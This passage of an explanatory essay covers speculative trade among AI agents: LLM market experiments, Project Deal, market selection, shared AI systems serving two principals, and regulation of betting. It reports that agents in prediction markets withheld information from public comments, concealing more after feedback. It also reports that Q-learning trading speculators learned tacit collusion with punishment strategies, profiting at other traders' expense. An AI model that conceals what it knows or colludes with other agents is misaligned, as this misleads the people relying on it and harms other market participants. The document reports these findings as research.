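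Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models.

Copies of the same model traded with one another in most of the single-model markets. All agents start with the same portfolio and face the same dividends, so their portfolios can differ in value only if they trade. Portfolio values differed among the copies for 12 of the 14 models. Among copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the standard deviation of portfolio value was about 19, compared with a starting value of 156. Copies of DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly identical portfolios throughout, so they can hardly have traded at all.

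Copies of the same model also disagree when they have nothing to trade. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) asked groups of six copies to forecast a price. They tested 15 models, and only the copies of Gemini 3 Flash always agreed.

### How much of the trade comes from disagreement

Ouyang and Sui measure disagreement as the standard deviation of the agents' average price forecasts. Each extra unit of disagreement in a period went with 323 more units of trade by value. The figure falls to 217 after they account for differences between markets and between rounds. The relationship is statistically clear, but disagreement alone explains only about 3% of the variation in volume. The same calculation predicts trades worth about 61 units, or roughly four shares, in a period when every agent has the same average forecast.

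Some of this remaining trade may come from indifference. At a price of 14, a share and the equivalent cash earn the same on average, so an agent that doesn't mind risk has no reason to prefer one over the other.

Agents also traded for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. An agent whose shares had risen above the price it paid was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller, although the purchase price has no bearing on what a share will earn. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Ouyang and Sui accounted for the agent's expectations. Human investors behave the same way, a pattern economists call the disposition effect.

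Payments for forecasting could also affect trade. An agent receives 5 units for each forecast within 2.5 of the actual price. It could earn up to 315 units from forecasts, while its starting portfolio would grow to about 414 if it never traded. An agent might therefore trade to keep the price close to its earlier forecasts, although one agent among 20 has limited influence on the price.

Individual agents' trades follow their stated beliefs. An agent that expected a return 10 percentage points higher in the current period was 5 to 7 points more likely to be a net buyer. If its written plan leaned towards buying, it was 20 points more likely to buy than if the plan was neutral. Ouyang and Sui consider this link much tighter than in human investors, whose portfolios respond only weakly to their stated expectations. The comparison is loose, because the human study measured how people divided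 their portfolios, while Ouyang and Sui measured whether an agent bought. The agents also write their forecasts just before their orders in the same reply, which probably makes the two more consistent.

The agents know the odds of each dividend and the final price of a share, so they can disagree only about prices along the way. Harrison and Kreps's investors, by contrast, disagree only about the dividends. Ouyang and Sui's agents forecast prices largely by extending recent trends. After a 10% return in the latest period, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by 4 to 6 percentage points, though they had read that the value never changes. Every agent sees the same past prices, so this habit produces disagreement only if some agents extend the trend further than others.

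### What a line in the prompt can do

Ouyang and Sui also added an instruction to every agent's prompt encouraging or discouraging one of 20 habits of thought. Without the instruction, the average price was 16.96.

| Habit | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an overpriced share to resell it | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Following price trends | 22.28 | 15.44 |
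| Believing that a new era has begun | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Fearing losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |
| Disagreeing with other investors | 16.78 | 16.25 |

A developer can therefore use a few sentences of instructions to change what agents will pay for an asset, even if the agents know its value. The instructions about disagreement made no clear difference to the price. Disagreement could still have affected how much the agents traded, but these results cover only prices. Every agent in a market received the same instruction. Telling half the agents to follow trends and the other half to ignore them would be a more direct way to create speculative trade.

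### Which position the copies support

The copies in Ouyang and Sui's market nearly had a common prior, and none had private information about the asset. If they had updated perfectly on the same prices, their forecasts would have continued to match.

The disagreement probably begins with the randomness in how a language model generates text. One copy of the model happens to write that the price will keep rising, saves this in its notes and reads it again in the next period. Another writes that the price is too high. Their notes and trading records then become more different, although both have the same information about the dividends. This supports the view that limited reasoning is enough to produce trade.

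A defender of different priors could reply that each copy's random choices are its prior. An experimenter can test this, though not from trades alone, by giving a copy the same notes and prices several times. If its forecasts vary as much between attempts as they differ from the other copies' forecasts, the copy has no stable prior of its own. Hanson's objection to priors that differ only by chance would also apply.

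The experiment is consistent with the no-trade theorem because the agents didn't know who else was in the market. A copy couldn't infer that the agent on the other side of a trade had started from the same beliefs. If it had known this, it might have treated the other agent's order as a sign that one of them had made a mistake.

It is also hard to tell whether learning reduced the trade. Prices rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, and volume peaked at about the same time as the price. But the agents knew the experimenters would buy back the shares for 14 after the last round, so the approaching deadline could have produced the same pattern without any learning.

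### How often prices leave the asset's value

An earlier experiment had suggested that AI agents would rarely produce bubbles. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested six older models and nineteen groups of people in 30-period markets for the same asset, and concluded that the models generally kept the price near 14. The average price in the human markets was typically about 21 away from 14, while prices among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were typically less than 1 away. Copies of GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 did produce smaller bubbles, as did one of the three markets that mixed all six models.

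Ouyang and Sui tested two of the same models as Henning and colleagues and got different results. The price was typically 4.3 away from 14 among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 away among copies of GPT-4o. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model, and the two papers may have averaged prices differently. Still, a model's behavior in one version of this market is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Small changes to a model can also matter. Llama 3.1 70B produced some of the largest bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets, while Llama 3.3 70B kept the price within about 0.2 of 14.

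Saxena and colleagues used a market in which bubbles form more easily. Six agents act as advisers to pension funds. For 50 periods, each forecasts the next price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3, while the interest rate is 5%. The asset is therefore worth 3/0.05 = 60. A formula sets the current price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if all the agents forecast 60 and 98 if they all forecast 100, so a high forecast is nearly correct when they all make it. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not how the price is calculated, and they earn more the closer their forecasts are to the price.

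Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

| Forecasters | Markets | Share with a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of o3 | 6 | 100% |
| Copies of o3-mini | 6 | 100% |
| Copies of OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 | 100% |
| Copies of Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% |
| Copies of Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% |
| Copies of each of ten other models | 6 to 20 per model | 0% |
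| People | 6 | 83% |
| Six different models | 50 | 52% |

Three of the ten models without bubbles, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast prices at or very near 60. The other seven made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from moderately capable models that can project an accelerating trend, don't rely on the asset's value, and are willing to make bold forecasts. Qwen3-14B supports this explanation, since it stopped producing bubbles when they turned off its step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's o3 fits the explanation less well, since it was one of the more capable models in the group and produced a bubble every time.

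About half of the mixed markets had a bubble, although only two of the six models in them produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. The mixed markets differed only in the random numbers used to generate the agents' replies. In some, the price stayed near 60 for 25 periods before it rose sharply.

This experiment shows how much the agents disagreed, but not who would have traded with whom, because no agent buys or sells anything. In the mixed markets, differences between the agents' forecasts accounted for 59% of their squared error, and errors in the average forecast accounted for the other 41%.

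### Learning from other agents' forecasts

Saxena and colleagues also placed one stronger model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models first forecast 60, as they did among their own copies. When the price rose, both stopped forecasting 60 and began to follow the trend.

This was a sensible response. Suppose the five Qwen agents forecast 200 and the sixth agent forecasts 60. The average forecast is 177 and the price is 171. An agent earns nothing if its forecast is more than 7 away from the price, so one that had forecast 60 for that period would earn nothing, even though the asset is worth 60.

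Gemini 3 Flash adapted more successfully than GPT-5 Mini. It tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and used those predictions to make its own. It earned an average of 536 per period, out of a possible 1,300, while the Qwen agents in the same markets earned 388. GPT-5 Mini shifted more gradually, from forecasting 60 to following the trend, and earned 320, while the Qwen agents around it earned 406. With Gemini 3 Flash in the market, prices also fell faster after a peak, taking about six periods to halve instead of nine. With GPT-5 Mini, bubbles took longer to form.

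Experience brought both models' forecasts closer to those of the other agents and further from the asset's value of 60. In the earlier examples of merging beliefs, agents watched events that their forecasts couldn't affect, such as coin tosses. Here the forecasts set the price, so agents that learn from the price can come to agree on one far from 60. Fudenberg and Levine's argument still applies to anyone who buys at 171 and holds the asset for its dividends, because those dividends will be worth only 60, but the loss could take a long time to show.

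Gemini 3 Flash may have had an unfair advantage. It sometimes referred to the price formula, which the experimenters hadn't given it, so its training data probably described the original human experiment. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

### Inferring what other traders know

The no-trade argument requires each agent to infer what the others know from their actions. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tests this ability directly. Three agents trade a contract whose payment depends on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country will exceed a million. Yes and no are equally likely for each fact, and the agents know this. They also know which facts each of them can see. Their combined information always determines the contract's value.

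The agents take turns trading with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it after each order. If an agent cares only about its profit from the current trade, it does best to trade until the price equals its own probability that the contract will pay. The next agent can then infer that probability from the price.

The experiment has four versions. In the first three, each agent sees a different fact. In the last, each agent sees two of the three facts.

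| Version | The contract pays 1 if | True answers | Correct price after each agent's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two answers are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the very hard version, the first agent can't see fact 1, the second can't see fact 2, and the third can't see fact 3. The first agent sees that facts 2 and 3 are both yeses. The contract therefore pays only if fact 1 is a no, so the agent sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have known that the contract was worthless and set the price at 0. Everyone can therefore infer from the price of 0.5 that facts 2 and 3 are not both noes.

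The second agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If fact 3 had been a no, the second agent would have known that fact 2 was a yes. It can see fact 1 itself, so it would have known all three answers and moved the price to 0 or 1. Because the price didn't move, fact 3 must be a yes. The third agent can see that the first two facts are yeses, so it should conclude the contract is worthless.

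The third agent has to learn from a price that stayed the same. Geanakoplos's inattentive agents fail at this kind of inference when they don't notice that a message is missing.

The first 1,772 markets, run in January 2026, used eight models. Another 576, run in April, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the contract's true value.

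| Version | Four strongest teams, January | Teams of newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 22% | 17% |

The newer models did better in every version except the hardest, though their mistakes there were less severe. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30% across all the January teams to 10% in April, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. An agent that leaves the price at 0.5 avoids a large loss but hasn't worked out what the other agents know.

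People have similar difficulty. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites experiments in which most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others think. The very hard version is also a disguised form of a well-known puzzle, in which people deduce the colour of their own hats from what others say they don't know. The models from the first set could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but apparently none recognised it in the market. The successors to the April models may do better.

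### Trading after the information has run out

If agents reasoned correctly, the price would reflect all their information once each had taken a turn, and trade would stop. Some markets lasted six or nine rounds, which gave each agent a second or third turn. In the January markets, agents kept trading. They traded about 540 more shares in six-round markets than in three-round markets, and about 1,040 more in nine-round markets. They traded an average of 1,859 shares per market, compared with a predicted 1,114.

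The April average was 1,105, almost exactly as predicted, but partly because errors cancelled out. In most markets in the very hard version, the agents never made the large final trade that should have moved the price from 0.5 to 0.

In the January markets, agents lost an average of £46 each. They could have kept their £1,000 by not trading, and correct reasoning would have earned them £25. These agents had a common prior and received no new private information after the start, so their extra trade resembles that of people who bet when they should refuse. However, the markets don't test the no-trade theorem, because the market maker takes the other side of every trade and pays agents who move the price towards the truth. This gives agents a good reason to trade at first.

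Prices were no more accurate in the half of the markets where agents could post public comments. If everyone had been honest, the comments would have revealed the contract's value at once, but the agents often withheld what they knew. Their private notes were about twice as long as their public comments. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew that the market would last nine rounds. This looks more like a response to the round number than a deliberate plan.

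Before another 1,728 markets, the experimenter told the agents which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the first set. This feedback didn't measurably improve accuracy, and the agents concealed more. The result is only weak evidence against the view that learning ends trade, because these agents read a general summary of other markets, while Fudenberg and Levine's traders learn from their own gains and losses.

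### Trading on different tastes

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents had reasons to trade even without differing beliefs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each employee's agent a $100 budget. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and negotiated for them, and no human approved the deals. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

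Such deals pass the test of Gilboa and colleagues because two people can agree about every fact and still both gain when one sells the other a snowboard he no longer uses. The agents did need beliefs about what their owners liked, and these could be wrong. For example, one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others used the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The employees rated the two models' deals equally fair. A person with the weaker agent may still gain from such a trade, because the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, whereas in a purely speculative trade one person's gain is the other's loss.

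Project Deal shows that AI agents can find partners and settle on a price, but other agents have failed to complete trades that would benefit both sides. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers different private values for the same good. Six trades per round would have achieved all the possible gains. Agents running on GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades, often failing to reach a deal because they improved their offers a cent at a time. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini averaged between 5.5 and 6.2, and people in the original 1962 experiment made between 5 and 7.

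A lack of trade between AI agents is therefore weak evidence that they have understood why they shouldn't bet, because stubborn haggling can also prevent trade. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding a bonus for both sides of every trade, as Angrisani and colleagues did with people. Agents that refuse only zero-sum bets should start trading when the bonus makes it worthwhile, but agents that are bad at closing deals should still trade too little.

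## Who profits from trading on different beliefs

Both sides of a zero-sum bet can expect to gain, but at most one has a positive expected gain under the true probability. Over many bets, money should therefore move from worse forecasters to better ones, an idea economists call the market selection hypothesis. If it holds, the best forecaster eventually owns nearly all the wealth, and its beliefs set the prices.

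### How wealth moves to the better forecaster

Suppose the buyer and seller of the rain contract start with equal wealth. Every Saturday each divides all its wealth between a contract that pays 1 if it rains and a contract that pays 1 if it stays dry. If both value wealth by its logarithm, each divides its wealth in proportion to its forecast, whatever the prices. The buyer therefore puts 70% on rain and the seller puts 40%.

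The price of the rain contract is then the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth, which is 0.55 at the start. If it rains, the buyer's wealth is multiplied by 0.7/0.55 and the seller's by 0.4/0.55, so the buyer's share of the total rises from 50% to 64%. In general,

new share = old share × (probability the agent gave to what happened) / (price of what happened).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with shares of wealth in place of probabilities. The ratio of the seller's wealth to the buyer's is multiplied by 4/7 on a wet Saturday and by 2 on a dry one. If half of the Saturdays are wet, the ratio grows by a factor of 8/7 every two weeks. After a year the seller has 32 times as much as the buyer, who has 3% of the total.

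Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the speed of this transfer. If the true probability is *p* and an agent's forecast is *f*, the relative entropy is

*p* × ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

With *p* at 0.5, the relative entropy is 0.087 for the buyer and 0.020 for the seller. The logarithm of the ratio of the seller's wealth to the buyer's grows on average by the difference, 0.067 a week. Relative entropy sets this rate because each week multiplies an agent's wealth by the probability it gave to the outcome, so the average logarithm of that probability determines long-run growth.

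The agent whose forecast is numerically closer to the truth doesn't always win. If the true probability is 0.1, an agent that forecasts 0.01 is closer than one that forecasts 0.25, but its relative entropy is twice as high (0.14 against 0.07). The agent that forecasts 0.01 puts only 1% of its wealth on the event and loses nearly everything when the event happens.

Luck can hide the difference for a long time. If the true probability is 0.5, the buyer in the rain market has about a one in four chance of being ahead after a year, and less than a 1% chance after ten years.

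Market selection can also make prices less accurate. The rain contract starts at 0.55, which is 0.05 too high. Once the seller owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.4, which is 0.10 too low. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues more generally that when a market selects the single most accurate agent, it loses the accuracy it could have gained from opposite biases offsetting each other.

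### When the better forecaster doesn't win

An agent with good forecasts can ruin itself by betting too much. Suppose it correctly gives an event a probability of 0.6 and can bet at even odds. The logarithmic rule is to stake 20% of its wealth each time, which multiplies its wealth by about 7.5 over 100 bets if it wins 60 of them. If it stakes half its wealth each time, the same 60 wins leave it with about 3% of its starting wealth, even though every bet had a positive expected value.

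The first formal results on market selection depended on how agents bet. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes a 1992 paper by Blume and Easley on agents who all save at the same rate. In that paper, agents who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate forecasters may not be the wealthiest.

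The result is stronger if markets are complete, meaning that agents can trade a contract on every contingency. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any efficient allocation, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. An agent's attitude to risk makes no difference. The reason is that if two agents are equally patient, efficiency requires that

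λ₁ × P₁(history) × u₁′(c₁) = λ₂ × P₂(history) × u₂′(c₂).

Here P(history) is the probability an agent gave to everything that has happened so far, u′(c) is the value it places on a little more consumption, and the λs are fixed weights. If the first agent's probability for the history becomes tiny compared with the second's, the equation can hold only if the first agent values extra consumption enormously, which means it is consuming almost nothing.

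Greater patience can make up for worse forecasts. In the rain market, the logarithm of the ratio of the seller's wealth to the buyer's grows by 0.067 a week. If the seller's owner withdrew more than about 6.5% of the seller's wealth every week while the buyer's owner withdrew nothing, the buyer would end up with nearly all the wealth.

Learning can stop the transfer before the worse forecaster has lost everything. In the earlier example of two observers of a coin, H initially expected heads and T expected tails. If they bet in this kind of market and 60% of tosses come up heads, T's share of their combined wealth settles at about 8%. T loses money while its forecasts are worse than H's, but the two forecasts converge quickly enough to keep T from losing everything.

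However, an agent can learn the truth and still lose everything. Suppose one agent knows that a coin is fair, and another starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the learner has about 11% of their combined wealth. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, it has about 1%. Its forecasts are almost perfect by then, but its small errors add up without limit. This fits Blume and Easley's finding that the market selects among Bayesian learners by the size of their parameter space, which is roughly how much each has to learn. Blume and Easley later showed that the conditions for survival in these papers are necessary but not sufficient.

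Blume and Easley also show that selection can fail when markets are incomplete, because attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. Suppose agents can trade only shares in one company. An agent that is too optimistic about it may save more because it expects high returns, and the extra saving can outweigh its poor forecasts. AI agents that trade a few contracts on one exchange are closer to this case than to complete markets, so an agent with a large account balance may not be a good forecaster.

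### One AI with two owners

The same transfer can happen inside a single AI system that serves two people or organisations, called its principals. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how such a system should divide its efforts if its principals have different utility functions and beliefs. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no change to it could make one principal better off without making the other worse off, with each judging by their own beliefs.

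If the principals had the same beliefs, the system could give each one's utility a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum. John Harsanyi proved this for a common prior. Critch and Russell's Theorem 3 covers principals with different priors. It states that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, every action maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂].

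E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility according to its own beliefs, updated on the system's observations. P₁ is the probability that the first principal's prior assigned to those observations, taking the system's actions as given. The system therefore judges what is good for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and it gives more weight to whichever principal predicted the observations better.

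Suppose the weights start out equal, and before each observation one principal gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.5. The event happens twice.

| | First principal | Second principal | First principal's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Event happens | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.40/0.65 = 0.62 |
| Event happens again | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.32/0.445 = 0.72 |

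If the event then fails to happen, the first principal's weight drops to 0.51, because it had given that outcome a probability of only 0.2. These weights change by the same rule as the shares of wealth in the rain market. If each principal had logarithmic utility for money and the system divided a fixed budget between them, the weights would be their shares of the budget.

The proof relies on the system being able to choose at random between policies, which means the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. Every point on the efficient edge of that set maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Maximising that sum is the same problem as serving a single principal whose world depends on a hidden, imaginary coin flip. With probability *w*₁ the first principal's beliefs are correct and its utility counts, and with probability *w*₂ the second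 principal's beliefs are correct and its utility counts instead. A system that solves this problem learns about the coin from its observations by Bayes' rule, so the weights change.

### Bets that nobody named

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half a cake, 30 from a whole one and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

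A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is outside that range, the same person always gets the whole cake, whatever its colour.

Alice and Bob did not have to mention a bet on the colour for their contract to include one. If the contract left out a bet that both would accept, adding it would make both better off by their own beliefs, so the contract would not be Pareto-optimal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes the system as settling a bet on its input at every step, so that no further bet it could settle would appeal to both principals. A principal can therefore lose influence over the system by being wrong about something unrelated to its goals. In one of Critch's examples, Alice believes the Four Horsemen will arrive the next day with 90% probability, and Bob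 with 20%. If their weights start out equal and the Horsemen do not arrive, Alice's weight falls to 0.11.

Fudenberg and Levine's argument requires that traders can stop betting once they notice they are losing. Human traders can do this, but the principals of a shared system can't, because the bets are built into its policy. They lose more slowly only if their beliefs improve as the system makes observations.

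The loser may have a reason to break the contract. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain "willing to uphold the contract" after its implicit bets are settled. Bob prefers the bet to an even split before anyone sees the cake, but if the cake turns out to be red, he gets nothing and would gain 20 by forcing the robot to share it.

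In the example with the two events, the second principal's weight has fallen to 0.28. It may have a reason to be patient, because if it still believes that the event has a probability of 0.5, it expects its weight to rise to 0.35 on average after the next observation. But it would be better off still if it could reset the weights to one half. If either principal could leave at any time with 40% of the budget, the second would be tempted to leave after the first event, when its weight falls to 0.38. A contract that shifts the weights therefore needs a penalty for leaving, a system that neither principal can change alone, or a limit on how far the weights can move.

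Critch lists other gaps in the theory. It assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may want to trade some of her weight for his information. The principals may also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate what they could get without an agreement. And a Pareto optimal contract isn't necessarily fair, since it may serve only one principal.

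### Reinforcement learners that profit together

An AI trader can also profit by trading less aggressively if its competitors do the same. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets with two Q-learners as speculators. In every period, both speculators know what an asset is worth. They trade alongside noise traders, a market maker who sets the price, and investors who buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, without trying to work out its current value.

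The speculators have the same information and beliefs as each other, so their profits come from everyone else.

| Market | Each speculator | Investors who ignore current value | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise trading | +54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Much noise trading | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Even more noise trading | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

The market maker roughly breaks even in all three markets. In the last one, the investors profit too, because noise traders push the price so far from the asset's value that even a simple rule makes money. If few of these investors are present, the speculators earn much less and take their profits mainly from noise traders.

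If both speculators place large orders, the price moves close to the asset's value and leaves them little profit. They cannot communicate, but in all these markets they learn to place smaller orders than competing traders should, and both earn more as a result. With little noise trading, their profits are about 10% above the competitive level, which is about three quarters of the extra profit they could earn by acting as a single trader.

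How they learn this depends on the amount of noise. With little noise, a large price movement usually means that one of them placed a large order. Early in training, both try actions at random and learn that large orders are profitable. Once they mostly choose the actions they estimate to be best, both place large orders, and the resulting prices leave them with low profits. They gradually learn that a large order after a period of moderate prices leads to this outcome, so they switch to smaller orders in that case. They still place large orders after a large price movement, which acts as a punishment.

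Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one speculator to place a larger order for a single period. That speculator earned more than usual in that period, and the other earned less. In the next period, both placed large orders and both earned less than usual. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the speculators, the extra profit disappeared.

When there is a lot of noise, the speculators don't react to each other. Like Tran and Yu's Q-learners, they give up on large orders that lost money through bad luck, in this case because noise traders happened to trade in the same direction. A lucky result has no lasting effect, because the learner repeats the order and later results correct its estimate. The learner is most likely to abandon large orders because their results vary most. Dou and colleagues compare the effect to risk aversion and call it "artificial stupidity".

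In this case, poor learning is profitable as long as both speculators do it. The faster they forget old results, the larger the extra profit, which mostly disappears if they forget very slowly. One speculator could gain by learning better than the other, but both earn less if both learn well. When Dou and colleagues let the speculators choose how quickly to forget, they settled on forgetting fast. The market therefore doesn't simply reward the agent with the best beliefs, as the selection hypothesis suggests it should.

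The amounts in the table depend on the simulation, which Dou and colleagues present as a proof of concept. The speculators remember only one past period and needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. The investors and noise traders never change their behaviour or run out of money. Such losses would drive some real traders away, and the speculators' profits would shrink.

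### Skill and luck in a trading record

In a simulation, the experimenter knows what the asset is worth and can run the market thousands of times. The owner of an AI agent that trades with real money has only one trading record from which to judge whether the profit came from better beliefs or from luck.

Comparing several agents makes the problem harder, because the winner of a contest is likely to be one of the luckiest. Suppose ten agents each make 50 independent bets at even odds. Nine have no skill and a 50% chance of winning each bet, while the tenth has a 55% chance. The skilled agent finishes first about one time in four, rising to about three times in four if each agent makes 500 bets.

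The number of trades can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. An agent that buys the same rising currency 50 times in a month has made closer to one bet than 50. If several agents buy it, they will all profit, even if none of them knew anything. Comparing each agent's profit with the profit from buying and holding the currency would remove some of this effect. Position size matters too. An agent that borrows to double its bets will often lead a short contest without having better forecasts than anyone else, and will also often finish last.

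An owner can learn more by scoring the agent's forecasts than by looking at its profit. If the agent states a probability before every event, the owner can multiply together the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes and compare the result with the same product for the market's prices. The ratio of the two products is the one that determines how wealth is divided in the rain market. It doesn't depend on how much the agent bet, and it includes events the agent didn't bet on. But it measures only the quality of the forecasts, and an agent with good forecasts can still lose money through fees, excessive bets or orders that move the price against it.

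### Is belief-driven trade worth allowing?

The standard argument for allowing two agents to bet is that both want to. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) defends this argument for the narrow case in which two investors know that they disagree, know that only one can be right on average, and harm nobody else by betting. Economists usually consider a trade good if it makes both parties better off by their own judgement, and Duffie asks why this trade should be treated differently. Stopping it could, for example, prevent someone who thinks a market is in a bubble from betting against those who don't.

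Duffie was responding to Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who proposed a regulator that would approve new financial products only if people were likely to use them more for insurance than for gambling. They argue that a bet makes both sides' incomes riskier without increasing their combined income, so it harms people who dislike risk.

Gilboa and colleagues are more cautious. They test whether all parties could want a trade under a single shared belief. A pure bet never passes if the parties start without risk and don't enjoy taking it, because under any single belief at least one of them expects no gain and has no reason to accept the risk.

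Gilboa and colleagues use a duel to illustrate the problem without money. Two gentlemen each think they have a 90% chance of killing the other, and each would leave town if he thought his own chance of dying was above 20%. Both prefer to fight, but only because they disagree about who will win. One of them must die, so under any shared belief at least one would have a 50% or greater chance of being killed and would rather leave.

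Alice and Bob's cake contract also fails the test. Alice prefers it to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Whatever colour the cake is, their utilities add up to 30 under the contract and 40 under an even split. A shared AI system that is Pareto-optimal in Critch and Russell's sense can therefore reduce its principals' total utility with their full consent.

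Gilboa and colleagues don't count a trade that fails the test as an improvement, but they don't claim that the parties would be better off without it. Brunnermeier and colleagues go further, with a criterion that can rank an allocation without bets above one with bets even if everyone wants to bet, as long as this ranking holds under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs.

A weakness of Gilboa and colleagues' approach is that it allows any shared belief to justify a trade, including a belief that all the parties reject. In one of their examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units and can put them into a joint project.

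| State | Abigail receives | Bart receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. The project passes the test because both would want it if the three states were equally likely, although both consider state 3 impossible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make a bad trade pass by adding an imaginary state in which everyone does extremely well. Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid this by considering only averages of the parties' own beliefs. But if at least one party must be wrong, all of them may be, and the correct belief may not be any average of theirs.

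Gilboa and colleagues' test is easy to compute once someone has specified the possible states, the payments and the parties' utility functions, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal their beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large trade to present one belief under which none of them loses. The parties can't get a pure bet past the test by splitting it into smaller trades if each trade only moves existing money between them, because such trades can't add up to a pure bet if each one passes the test.

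Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, propose another criterion, which ranks whole market structures when beliefs differ. They compare complete markets with markets that have borrowing limits, transaction costs or missing contracts. One reason to consider such restrictions is market selection, through which an agent with worse beliefs can lose nearly everything it owns in a complete market. A borrowing limit or a missing contract may leave it with something to live on.

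Duffie doubts that beliefs deserve different treatment from tastes. Someone who thinks rain is likely can make the same bets as someone who values money more on wet days, so a law that allowed trade based on tastes but banned trade based on beliefs would have to treat identical behaviour differently. Gilboa and colleagues reply that people do treat the two differently. We ask experts how likely an event is, and we tell people that their beliefs are unreasonable, but we don't usually say that about a preference for apples.

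Duffie's practical objection is harder to answer. A regulator who sees a trade can't easily tell why the parties made it. A trader that gives rain a probability of 0.7 and has a standard form of risk aversion makes the same trades as one that gives rain a probability of 0.4 but stands to lose 1.25 units if it rains. The second trader is hedging, and the first could claim to be hedging too. Market makers also take risks in the hope of profit, but they make it easier for others to trade. Investors who research a company speculate on what they find, and their trades make prices more informative. On an anonymous exchange, an order may be split among many counterparties with different motives. Duffie concludes that anyone who wants to ban belief-driven trade needs a better justification and a way to enforce the ban without stopping useful trade.

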